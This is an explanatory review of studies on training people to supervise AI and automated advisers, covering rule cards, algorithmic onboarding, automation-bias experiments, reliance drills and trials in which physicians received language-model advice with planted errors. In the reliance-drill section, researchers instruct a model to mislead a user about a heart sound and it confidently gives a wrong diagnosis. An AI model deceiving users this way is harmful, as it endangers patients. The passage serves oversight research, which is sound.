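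Students who saw only correct readings did no better than chance. Seeing errors helped a little, and mixing correct and incorrect readings worked about as well as showing them in separate blocks. In Study 2, adding the rule card to practice did not improve scores. In Study 4, the card raised scores by 11 percentage points even without practice, and scores after practice alone did not differ significantly from scores with the card alone or with both.

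These results don't show that rules teach better than examples. The students who learned from examples got no feedback, and the feedback in the "practice only" condition explained the rule. A fair comparison would give both groups the same amount of feedback.

The test also became easier. Untrained students' scores rose from 65% in Study 2 to 73% in Study 3, after Linja had removed digits that fitted more than one rule. She had already replaced digits that fitted none. This selection matters because the rules are not very accurate. Applying the rule about zeros to all 200 zeros she had checked would have predicted 138 of them correctly, or 69%. A score of 91% therefore shows that students learned the rules, but they would probably do worse on unselected digits.

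Errors are also much rarer in ordinary use. Suppose a trained student could still identify 91% of the errors and 91% of the correct readings in an ordinary batch of 1,000 digits, of which the classifier gets 108 wrong. The student would correctly predict 98 errors and wrongly predict another 80. An untrained student, at a rate of 74%, would correctly predict 80 and wrongly predict 232. Training would remove most of the false predictions, but nearly half of the errors the trained student predicted would still be correct readings.

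### Complaints from Tesla drivers

The fifth experiment used Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which drives the car while a person watches and stays ready to take over. The software is less like an AI adviser, because the car acts unless the driver stops it. Linja had no such car, so she took her rules from 273 statements that Tesla drivers posted online in the first six weeks of a wider release in October 2021. Two rules were about driving in the wrong part of the road, and two were about hesitating at stop signs and turns.

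Forty-seven students with driving licences each learned two of the four rules and then took a test on all four. They watched 12 short videos, which froze at a critical moment, and wrote down what the car would do next. Scores were 30% higher for the rules the students had learned. Half the students learned one pair of rules and half learned the other, so the gain can't come from one pair being easier.

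Complaints are a poor basis for estimating how likely a fault is, because drivers rarely post about the many times the car keeps to its lane. Linja therefore replaced percentages with a traffic-light rating that combined how likely a fault was with how dangerous it was. A rare but deadly fault, the kind a supervisor most needs to understand, has no clear colour under this system.

She also measured trust with a questionnaire on which 1 was the lowest score. The average fell from 3.07 at the start to 2.87 after training and 2.70 after the test. Students had watched the car make mistakes, and some said they were surprised by questions on rules they had not learned. Of 13 students she interviewed, five were less likely to buy such a car after the training, four were more likely, and four had not changed their minds.

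Lower trust may be reasonable after people learn about real faults, but it doesn't show that they supervise better. Nobody in the experiment had to decide when to take the wheel. A driver who had learned only to distrust the car might take over too often.

### Letting an algorithm find the weak spots

Linja had to find her rules by hand. Another group of researchers has tried to automate that step for "onboarding", their term for the training people get before they start working with an AI.

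Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, assumed that people judge a new case by remembering similar ones. Their algorithm picks teaching examples one at a time, choosing whichever would prevent the most errors by the person and AI together if the learner applied its lesson to all similar cases. Online workers answered questions about text passages with help from an AI and found out whether they and the AI had been right. They then saw what similar cases had in common and wrote their own lesson about when to trust the AI. About half correctly worked out where the AI failed, and they then performed better than the rest. They may have been more capable to begin with, so this comparison can't show how much the lessons helped.

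In the next version, people no longer had to work out the pattern themselves. The method of Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, has five steps:

1. People judge a set of cases alone and with the AI, without training. This shows where each does better and when people already choose the AI's answer.
2. A program turns each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases lie close together, like neighbouring towns on a map.
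3. The algorithm searches this map for a region in which a single instruction, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would prevent the most errors. It then looks for the next region.
4. A language model describes the region in words, using some cases from inside it and some from outside. The program finds cases that don't fit the description and asks for a better one.
5. The learner judges a case from the region, finds out who was right, and then sees the description, the instruction and more cases of the same kind. The program repeats any lesson the learner got wrong.

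The algorithm scores each region by the errors that its instruction would save:

gain = errors people make now − errors they would make by following the instruction

Suppose a region contains 100 night-time photographs, and people now get 30 of them wrong while the AI gets 18 wrong. The instruction "use the AI" then has a gain of 12. A region where people already make the right choice has no gain, so the algorithm doesn't create a lesson for it. The algorithm also limits the size of each region and can require that the same instruction be best for most of the cases inside it.

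The fourth step corrects descriptions that are too broad. In one example, the region contained empty highways at night, but the first description left out that they were empty. The program found a busy city street at night that resembled the description, and the language model eventually added that the highway was uncongested.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In one, people decided whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early language model. Everyone who worked with the AI first saw general facts about its accuracy. Each figure below is the share of correct final answers.

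| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no onboarding | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Onboarding and on-screen instructions | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| On-screen instructions only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Simpler onboarding, with regions from an older algorithm | 80.4% | – |

Onboarding raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, the only statistically significant improvement over people who had the AI but no onboarding. The people who had onboarding also did better than the AI alone, so they can't have improved just by accepting more of its answers. This is better evidence than the used-car experiment gave that people could tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

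The algorithm's contribution is less clear. Mozannar and colleagues argue that the improvement wasn't just familiarity with the task, because the simpler onboarding produced no significant gain. But the two kinds of onboarding differ by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so chance could explain the difference. Practice with feedback may have produced much of the improvement, as it may have in Linja's experiments.

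Onboarding didn't help people with the exam questions. Showing the instructions on screen without onboarding seemed to make people slower and less accurate, though the drop in accuracy was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers suggest that people could already tell when to be careful, because GPT-3.5's explanations often included statements of uncertainty.

### Newer tests on language models

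Both lines of work are partly out of date. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, Linja's classifier was simple even in 2023, and there seems to be no published test of her rule cards on a language model.

In the closest recent study, *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked why earlier attempts to teach people a language model's failures had not fully succeeded. They found that such models do have patterns of failure to teach, but concluded that automatic methods need to get better at finding them. In a user study, teaching helped people anticipate when the model was likely to be wrong, but didn't improve the accuracy of people and model working together.

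People can also learn how reliable a model is by using it, if someone tells them the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who got this feedback relied more on reliable models than on unreliable ones. But when people were unsure of their own answers, a consistently unhelpful model still persuaded them 61% of the time. The rate fell to 21% (not significantly above chance) only among people who were already very confident and had feedback showing that the model was unhelpful.

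In one of these experiments, people followed the model 83% of the time on the first trial, which is a reason to teach them how it fails before they start using it. Given the 61% figure, such lessons will probably not be enough for people who have no firm view of their own.

### From predicting an error to correcting it

Stringham and colleagues' results support the objection to cognitive tutorials that predicting an AI's behaviour isn't the same as correcting it. Linja's students learned to predict that the classifier would read an open 0 as a 6, but anyone who sees the 0 can correct the classifier without a rule card. When supervisors can't tell what the right answer is, knowing the AI is probably wrong doesn't give them a better one. On the exam questions, people who ignored GPT-3.5 had to rely on their own knowledge, which gave the right answer only 52.8% of the time.

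Stringham and colleagues reply that researchers should judge teaching by whether people can use the patterns to anticipate errors, not by joint accuracy. Teaching can indeed help people without raising joint accuracy much. If a failure pattern covers 10% of cases and the supervisor's accuracy on those cases rises from 50% to 70%, overall accuracy rises by only two percentage points, which a small experiment would probably miss.

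Teaching doctors to predict an AI's mistakes is worthwhile if it leads them to take actions that reduce wrong decisions, such as looking up a drug or asking a colleague. The traffic-light experiment shows that lessons can improve decisions when people have a reasonable chance of being right without the AI. A rule card for supervisors could therefore include advice on how to find the right answer when the AI is likely to be wrong, which Linja's cards for the classifier didn't need.

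### When the system changes

A tutorial can also go out of date as soon as the next version of the AI is released. For example, one of Linja's sample rules for ChatGPT warned that it had access to information only up to a certain date, which is no longer true when a chatbot can search the web.

An outdated rule can do more harm than no rule. If an update enabled the classifier to read 95% of open zeros correctly, a supervisor who still expected a 6 would be wrong about nearly all of them. Klein and Baxter's theory of knowledge shields suggests that experienced users might explain away the first signs of the change.

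Linja replies that updating takes few resources. She developed the Tesla material in less than six weeks, without a car or any inside information. For experienced users, she proposes, but has not tested, a card that shows the old behaviour beside the new to help them unlearn the old rule. An organisation could also keep the cases each card is based on and run them through every new version of the AI before its staff use it. It would then know which cards to withdraw, but not which new failures had appeared.

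*Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) takes the objection further, arguing that lessons about what a specific AI knows are likely to become obsolete. It recommends teaching people to adjust their mental models instead. One beginner in the study assumed that the AI in a programming tool could see her data, because another product could. She realised that it couldn't only after more than five failures.

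Her mistake would fit in the matrix's cell for user confusion, and one sentence in a tutorial could have prevented it. The next update might make that sentence useless, but the habit of first checking what an AI can see would remain useful. General teaching about AI may therefore stay useful longer. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a workshop of that kind helped students judge a language model's answers. A course could teach the general habit and use the current system's faults for practice.

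### Whether there are stable failures to teach

A language model's failures are harder to sort into rules than the digit classifier's. The classifier had one task and ten possible answers, while people use a language model for almost anything and it replies in open-ended text. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this versatility complicates the older ways of measuring and reducing over-reliance. They also point to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Whether the model fails may then depend on the user's wording as well as the subject of the question.

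The exam experiment shows that finding a pattern may not be enough. Mozannar and colleagues deliberately included five subjects in which GPT-3.5 did significantly worse than average and five in which it did significantly better. Onboarding did not change accuracy, even though there were real differences to teach.

The objection is weaker when an organisation uses the model for one task. A hospital that used it only to summarise patient records could have doctors check several hundred summaries, identify the facts the model left out most often, and write cards about those. The cards would apply only to that hospital's model, instructions and type of record. The hospital could also write a card about sycophancy: "If your question suggests a diagnosis, the model may agree with it." To fill in the probability, the hospital would have to ask the model about the same patients with and without a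 suggested diagnosis and count how often the answer changed.

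## Process-control experiments: letting trainees meet the machine's failures

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology let trainees experience a machine's failures, rather than read about them beforehand as they would on a rule card, then measured whether the experience made them check the machine more carefully. The machine was conventional automation that diagnosed a short list of known faults, so the results apply to AI advisers only by inference. But the researchers logged every check people made, which few experiments on AI advice have done.

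### A spacecraft with a fault-finding aid

Participants in these experiments supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. The system keeps oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An automated aid then raises an alarm, diagnoses the fault and recommends a repair. Participants can accept the diagnosis or work out another one. Meanwhile, they have to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears at random, so checking the aid takes time away from other work.

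The readings needed for a check are hidden. Clicking on a tank, a flow meter or a graph reveals its reading for ten seconds, and the program records the click. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, explain how they turn these clicks into a measure of complacency. For each fault, they worked out which checks would confirm the diagnosis beyond doubt. A simple fault needs two readings and a harder one needs three or four. The hardest need two readings and two test adjustments to the system. The score is a fraction:

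checking score = necessary checks made ÷ necessary checks

An operator who opens three of four necessary readings scores 0.75. The further the score falls below 1, the more complacent the operator.

The result depends on which readings the researchers count. In one experiment, people opened fewer of the merely useful readings over time but kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. A score based on all useful readings would have made them look increasingly complacent, although they had mostly just learned to check efficiently. The score also rests on the assumption that every diagnosis deserves a full check, however reliable the aid is. That was fair in Berlin, where the researchers had told everyone to check, but an employer might reasonably want less checking.

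### Training with wrong diagnoses, then with missed alarms

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports the laboratory's first training experiment, which had 24 participants. Some encountered wrong diagnoses during training, and the rest were told only that the aid might fail. Those who had encountered wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the system more often while the aid was silent. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, five of the 24 participants (21%) followed it, too few to show whether the training prevented errors as well as increasing checks.

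Bahner and colleagues then tested a different kind of failure, in which the aid missed faults. They trained 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for not following the procedure. On the first day, the students learned to find faults without help. On the second, they practised with the aid on ten faults, after a warning that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter gave them feedback on which faults they had detected. For the other half, it caught all ten. Every diagnosis the aid gave was right in both groups.

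The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Had met missed alarms | Had only been warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 18.2% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 18.2% | 22.2% |
| Relevant readings opened before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
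| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The training greatly reduced omission errors at the first missed alarm. With about ten people in each group, the exact percentages are unreliable, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The other group had caught up by the second missed alarm, because they had now experienced one during the test. The training therefore taught people something they would also have learned from the first failure on the job. It is most useful where that failure could kill someone, or where people might never discover it.

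The training did not reduce commission errors, in which people follow a wrong diagnosis from the aid. The comparison between the groups is weak evidence, though, because the wrong diagnosis came last, when everyone had already seen the aid miss at least two faults. Better evidence comes from the first nine faults, before the aid had failed in the test, when both groups checked its diagnoses equally little. On these faults, participants who later followed the wrong diagnosis had opened 49% of the relevant readings, and those who caught it had opened 89%.

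### From one kind of failure to another

People in both experiments became more careful about the function that had failed in training but not about the other function. In Plott and colleagues' terms, this is near transfer without far transfer.

A later experiment, published in 2016, also tested whether training on one failure protects people against another. In it, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on a similar simulation. Some had an aid that worked perfectly, some had one that gave wrong diagnoses, and some had one that missed faults. A week later, everyone met both kinds of failure. Those who had trained with the aid that missed faults showed very strong automation bias when it gave a wrong diagnosis. They may have learned to believe its diagnoses because, during training, it was right whenever it raised an alarm. Across the experiment, wrong diagnoses led to far more operator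 errors than missed faults did.

Bahner and colleagues regard this separation as partly good. An aid with a poor alarm may still diagnose faults well, so it is sensible for an operator to trust each function according to its own record. They recommend that training include at least one failure of each of the machine's functions.

Exposing trainees to each kind of failure is practical for an aid with two functions, but harder for a language model. If the Berlin results carry over, doctors who have caught a model inventing facts in patient summaries may check each stated fact more carefully, but still not look for facts the model left out. A hospital would need to train them on both kinds of error, and on any others it knows about.

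### One failure at the start of the shift

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tested how long the effect of a single failure lasts. The study gave 88 engineering students an aid that carried out the whole repair once they confirmed its diagnosis. For half the students, the first diagnosis was wrong. Everyone then saw either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that final diagnosis.

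| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
| One earlier wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |

The early failure cut commission errors from about 20% to under 5%. The difference was only seven people, but it was statistically significant. It also fits how thoroughly the students had checked the readings beforehand. In the longer sessions, those who had experienced a failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and did not take significantly longer to decide.

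The students' ratings of their trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and then slowly recovered over the next 20 correct diagnoses, but their checking stayed high throughout. A trainer who used a trust questionnaire to decide when people needed a refresher might therefore call them back too early.

Fewer commission errors could mean higher sensitivity or just more caution. Manzey and colleagues do not report how often each group rejected correct diagnoses, but another of their experiments suggests that checking in this simulation mostly improves sensitivity. In that experiment, 42 people each used one of three versions of the aid. They accepted nearly all of its correct diagnoses, and 24 of them caught its only wrong one. If they rejected one correct diagnosis in a hundred, their d′ would be about 2.5, compared with 0.31 for the used-car buyers advised by GPT-5.1.

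The task explains much of that gap. On the spacecraft, the readings always showed clearly when a diagnosis was wrong, and the students had spent hours learning to interpret them. People estimating the fair price of a used car have no such reading to check. Getting people to check an AI adviser will help less when the available evidence doesn't settle the question.

### Looking without seeing

People sometimes missed the aid's error even after a complete check. Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis in the experiment with three versions of the aid, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. People who caught the error spent longer on each reading than usual, while those who missed it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right.

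In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the final decision and asked the students what they had seen. Five of the 11 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis had made all the necessary checks, but four of these could not correctly report what the checks showed. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the diagnosis implied, when it was much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he couldn't clearly explain why.

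A supervisor could therefore complete every item on a checklist and learn nothing from it. A trainer might instead ask trainees, before they open a reading, to say what it should be if the advice is right, and then to report the actual value. The Berlin researchers did not test this, but it would give trainees an expectation that the reading could contradict, in line with the recommendations of data/frame theory.

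### "Cannot be prevented by training or instructions"

Parasuraman and Manzey wrote in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This conclusion needs some explanation, because Manzey had also worked on the Berlin experiments, in which training clearly made a difference.

In experiments on conventional automation, experts as well as novices made both omission and commission errors. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. Training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Having a second person didn't reduce either.

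The Berlin experiments are consistent with the conclusion about instructions. The researchers warned every participant that the aid could fail, yet 80% of those who received only the warning overlooked the first fault that the aid missed. In a later study by Lyell and colleagues, medical students also did badly after a similar warning.

The evidence supports the claim that meeting a failure during training reduces errors of the same kind for at least two hours. No method in these experiments eliminated the errors, since two of the 44 students who had met an early failure still followed the next wrong diagnosis. The review's statement that training cannot prevent the errors is therefore consistent with these experiments if "prevented" means eliminated, but Skitka and colleagues' result and the Berlin results contradict it if it means that training is useless. Two years after the review, Manzey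 and colleagues themselves wrote that experiencing failures may be an effective countermeasure.

These experiments don't show whether exposing trainees to the machine's failures still works after a year. The participants were students who used the aid for a few hours, and Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects develop over months and years in real jobs. The students also found out quickly when the aid had failed, because a wrong repair left the alarm on, but many supervisors of AI advice never find out that the advice was wrong. The experiments on consistently wrong assistants showed a similar effect with language models when people got feedback.

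### Planting wrong advice at work

An organisation could give its staff the same experience with the AI they use. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose secretly inserting mistakes into an AI's advice to see who notices. They designed the drill mainly as a test for over-reliance, followed by training for those who fail. The Berlin results suggest that the drill itself could train staff.

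One of their examples is a clinic where an AI drafts replies to patients' emails and doctors check them before sending. The drill has five steps:

1. Decide what mistake to plant. It should be important but not obvious, and one that the doctor would not have made alone.
2. Assess the risk. The clinic could set up the software to block any email that contains a planted mistake, and let doctors suspend drills when a patient needs an urgent answer.
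3. Run the drill without warning, perhaps on one draft in a thousand.
4. Look for harm. The clinic makes sure that no false information reached a patient, explains the drill to the doctor, and watches for doctors who have become too suspicious of the AI.
5. Correct over-reliance. A doctor who missed the mistake hears about it at once, and one who keeps missing them takes a course. If many doctors fail, the clinic changes how it uses the AI or stops using it.

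The AI can produce the mistakes itself. Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, to mislead its user about a patient with an unusual heart sound. The model confidently attributed the sound to a narrowed heart valve. Without that instruction, it usually gave the right answer, a hole between the heart's upper chambers.

The main benefit of drills is that an organisation can find out about over-reliance before a real mistake hurts someone. Hunter and colleagues also think drills might lower insurance premiums, reassure customers, and help firms meet legal duties on over-reliance. They compare drills to the fake scam emails that many companies send their staff, which specialist firms already sell as a service.

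Live drills also have serious drawbacks. A planted mistake could cause real harm, so Hunter and colleagues would never run them in settings such as nuclear command. Employees who expect to be tricked may become anxious, start rejecting good advice, or switch to a chatbot that their employer doesn't monitor.

The clinic would therefore have to record how often doctors reject or needlessly rewrite good drafts, as well as how many planted mistakes they catch. If one draft in a thousand contained a planted mistake, a doctor who handles 50 drafts a day would see about one a month. If she caught six of twelve in a year, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 79%. The clinic could therefore detect a problem across a large department long before it could fairly identify an individual doctor who has one.

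Hunter and colleagues outline a trial they had not run. They would randomly divide at least 150 medical students into three groups and give them 50 to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions. One group would work alone, one would have AI advice, and one would have the same advice plus one or two planted errors, with feedback on whether they had noticed. The researchers would compare over-reliance on the AI and total scores, which would fall if the planted errors made students too suspicious of its advice. The Berlin results suggest adding a later test with a different kind of AI error, to see whether the lesson lasts and transfers.

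### Fake guns in real luggage

Airports use a similar method, called threat image projection, with the staff who screen luggage. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses a button to flag the bag as suspicious, a message shows that the threat was fake. If the screener misses the threat, a message shows that too. This gives screeners regular practice at finding threats that almost never turn up in real bags, and their managers a record of how many they find.

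The comparison with reliance drills is imperfect because the airport software plants a false object in the evidence, while a reliance drill plants a false statement in the advice. A screener who looks carefully at the image has a chance of seeing the gun, but a doctor may have to consult another source to discover that an email is wrong. People may also reasonably disagree about whether a sentence in an email is misleading, whereas a gun is plainly a threat.

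The airport method may be a better model for training against omission errors. A hospital could add an artificial tumour to a stored scan, have the AI mark nothing, and see whether the radiologist finds the tumour. Here too, the false cases would have to resemble real ones, because screeners could learn to recognise the pictures in the software's library and doctors the style of a model instructed to give wrong answers.

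### When the adviser is almost always right

Planted errors also address a problem that gets worse as AI improves. Reichenbach and colleagues describe how a reliable aid could gradually lead people to check it less. Each correct diagnosis increases their trust, which reduces the effort they put into checking. When they skip a check, nothing bad happens because the aid was right anyway, so they skip more.

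Their experiment supports only part of this account. Among students who met no early failure, trust rose as correct diagnoses accumulated. But they did not check significantly less, and those who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to follow the wrong one than those who had seen five. Two hours may be too short for the habit of checking to fade, and 20 correct answers in a row are few compared with what a good AI adviser can produce.

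Checking less can also be reasonable. If an adviser is wrong once in a thousand cases and a check takes five minutes, people spend about 83 hours checking for each error they catch. That is worthwhile if the error would kill a patient, but not if it is a misspelled name.

The employee who checks may weigh this differently from the employer, who pays for the mistakes. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises an argument by two of the school's professors, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, that motivating people to check becomes more expensive as AI errors become rarer. The summary includes no workplace data to support this argument.

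A more reliable AI can make it more expensive to get employees to check its work. Suppose a check takes effort that an employee values at €1 and always finds an error if there is one. The employer can't see whether the employee checks, so it pays a bonus for every case that turns out well. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, checking raises the chance of the bonus from 90% to 100%, so a bonus of €10 is just enough to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong one time in a thousand, checking raises the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, so the bonus has to be €1,000. The employer would have to pay that on every case, although the check matters in only one in a thousand.

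Bastani and Cachon conclude that a rational manager may delay using better AI, let it work unsupervised and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

Drills could make it much cheaper to reward checking, though this is not part of their argument. An employer that plants an error in one case in a hundred knows where those errors are and can pay €100 for each one an employee finds. This gives the employee the same reason to check, for about €1 per case. The employer would also have to deduct something each time the employee rejects good advice.

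Bastani and Cachon suggest using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know when to check. With such an AI, lessons about its particular failures could save money. Suppose the adviser that is wrong once in a thousand cases makes 90% of its errors within a recognisable 5% of cases. Checking only those cases would take about four hours per thousand instead of 83. The other 10% of errors would get through unless the employer also paid for spot checks on the cases that look safe.

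## Doctors in Pakistan: AI literacy training tested against wrong advice

To test AI literacy training, researchers in Pakistan planted errors in a language model's advice and gave it to doctors who had completed the training. AI literacy training teaches people in general terms what AI systems can do, how they fail and how to check their output. It should go out of date more slowly than lessons on one system's faults, and a hospital can give it to all its staff. European law also calls on employers to support this kind of training.

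### Six cases, three with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at the Lahore University of Management Sciences ran from June to August 2025. All 44 participating physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers.

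Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients from written descriptions. They could consult ordinary reference sources and ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each patient. Half the physicians, chosen at random, got the recommendations as ChatGPT had written them, while the other half got recommendations that contained errors for three of the six patients. According to the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to spot them.

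For each patient, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and suggested up to three next steps. Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received the faulty advice.

| | Advice without planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
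| Score for the top diagnosis alone | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These are averages over all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three, the physicians lost about 28 points on each case with an error. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a journal's summary service for doctors. If the errors harmed only those who consulted it, their loss on each of these cases was closer to 40 points.

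Both estimates could be too high, because a physician who noticed one planted error may have started to doubt ChatGPT's sound recommendations too, and lost points on those cases. Part of the 14 points would then come from under-reliance. The errors also seem to have harmed some physicians more than others. The standard deviation was 30.5 points in the group with errors and 19.7 in the other, which is what we'd expect if some physicians lost most of their points on a case while others caught the error.

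The size of the effect also depends on the scoring. A physician could earn 18 points for the best top diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable alternative, and at most one point for each of the other items. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), an earlier registration from Lahore University of Management Sciences, planned to give only two points for the best top diagnosis. The later scheme makes the total depend mostly on the item that a wrong recommendation is most likely to change. This weighting is defensible because the top diagnosis usually decides the treatment, but the 14-point effect doesn't mean that physicians got 14% more of their diagnoses wrong.

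A hospital can't use the result to predict its own error rate, because half of the recommendations in one group contained errors and no patient depended on the answers.

### Everyone had taken the course

The physicians were still vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training made them less vulnerable, because the researchers randomised the errors in the advice but not who took the course. The trained physicians lost 14 points. If untrained physicians would have lost 30, the course prevented about half the harm. If they would also have lost 14, it prevented none. They might even have lost less, if the course made physicians more trusting of the advice.

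The same group has run two other trials, and they leave the same gap.

| Trial | Physicians | Who had training | What the researchers randomised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to AI | 58 | Everyone | GPT-4o, or conventional resources only | 71.4% with AI, 42.6% without |
| Planted errors | 44 | Everyone | Errors in the advice | 73.3% with errors, 84.9% without |
| Display | 72 | Everyone | A reminder and a colour-coded rating | 7.6 points higher with them |

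The first of these trials, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, began in December 2024. The stated question in its abstract is whether training improves diagnosis when physicians have access to a language model, and the stated conclusion is that AI education is critically needed. But both groups received the training, so the adjusted difference of 27.5 points is the effect of giving trained physicians access to GPT-4o.

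That trial also shows how hard supervision is when the adviser is better than the supervisor. GPT-4o working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. The physicians beat it in 31% of cases, and Qazi told his university, LUMS, that these involved warning signs and contextual details that the AI seemed to have missed. The physicians therefore knew things that could have improved the AI's answers, but they lost more by departing from its advice or not reading it than they gained by correcting it.

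The Lahore trial had no untrained group, and results from another country can't replace one, though they do give a reason to run a proper comparison. In a 2024 American trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, physicians who had not taken the Lahore course gained only two points from access to GPT-4, with an interval from −4 to 8. The Pakistani physicians gained 27.5. But the Americans scored 74% with conventional resources, against 42.6% in Pakistan, so they had far less room to improve. The two trials also used different models and different cases.

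No published trial seems to have made that comparison, which would need four groups. Researchers could randomly assign physicians to take the course before or after the test, and separately assign them to receive sound advice or advice with planted errors. If the errors lowered untrained physicians' scores by 21 points and trained physicians' scores by 14, the course would have prevented a third of the drop.

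Such a trial would have to be much larger than the ones in Lahore. With 22 physicians in each of the four groups, and scores as variable as those in the planted-error trial, the standard error of that seven-point benefit would be about four points. The trial would need roughly 240 physicians in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. The researchers would also have to record how often each group rejected sound advice, since the course might only have made people more cautious.

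### A traffic light based on three other models

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the group's third trial, which tested a nudge rather than training. A nudge is a small change in how a choice appears that leaves people free to choose. Seventy-two physicians who already had AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model. This time, the recommendations for all the physicians contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Half the physicians also received the nudge.

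It had two parts, and both appeared when a physician opened the AI's recommendation. The top part was a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical test cases. The bottom part showed a rating of that recommendation, with a percentage and a coloured light. This was the average of ratings from three other language models of different families.

According to the Lahore University of Management Sciences' registration of this trial, the light is red when the average of the three models' ratings is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange when it is at or above that level but short of 100%, and green only at 100%. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, ratings of 95%, 80% and 50% for one patient's recommendation would average 75% and give a red light, while ratings of 95%, 90% and 85% would average 90% and give an orange one. Even a green light came with a warning to be careful.

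Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true benefit could therefore be trivial or as large as the drop in scores that planted errors caused in the earlier trial. The follow-up had no group with error-free advice, so it is unknown how much of the harm from the errors the nudge undid.

The 7.6 points are an average over faulty and sound recommendations. Physicians may have rejected more of the faulty ones, accepted more of the sound ones, or both, and only a breakdown by type of case can show whether their sensitivity rose. The trial also tested the reminder and the light together, so the reminder may have added nothing.

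Still, there is good reason to expect the light to raise sensitivity. Disagreement between these models carried information about whether the advice was right, unlike the conflicting verdicts in the used-car experiment, so the physicians got new evidence about each case.

The trial probably overstates how well the light works, for the same reason. The researchers wrote errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, and nothing led the three other models to make the same ones. In ordinary use, the models may get the same diagnosis wrong because they learn from much of the same text, and the light would then turn green on a wrong recommendation. A physician who relied on it would be trusting three other AIs instead of ChatGPT. A hospital that wants to use such a light should first check how often it turns red on errors that ChatGPT makes on its own.

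### What a display can and can't do

The display has a measured benefit against wrong advice, and the course doesn't. But everyone in the follow-up had taken a course, so its result doesn't show that a better display beats training. The display might work only for people who already know that the model can be wrong. It might also work just as well for untrained physicians, in which case the hospital could save 20 hours of each doctor's time.

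A display reaches every user at once, including those who skipped the course, and the developer can revise it when the model changes. But a doctor who opens a different chatbot on her phone no longer sees the display and has only her own habits to rely on.

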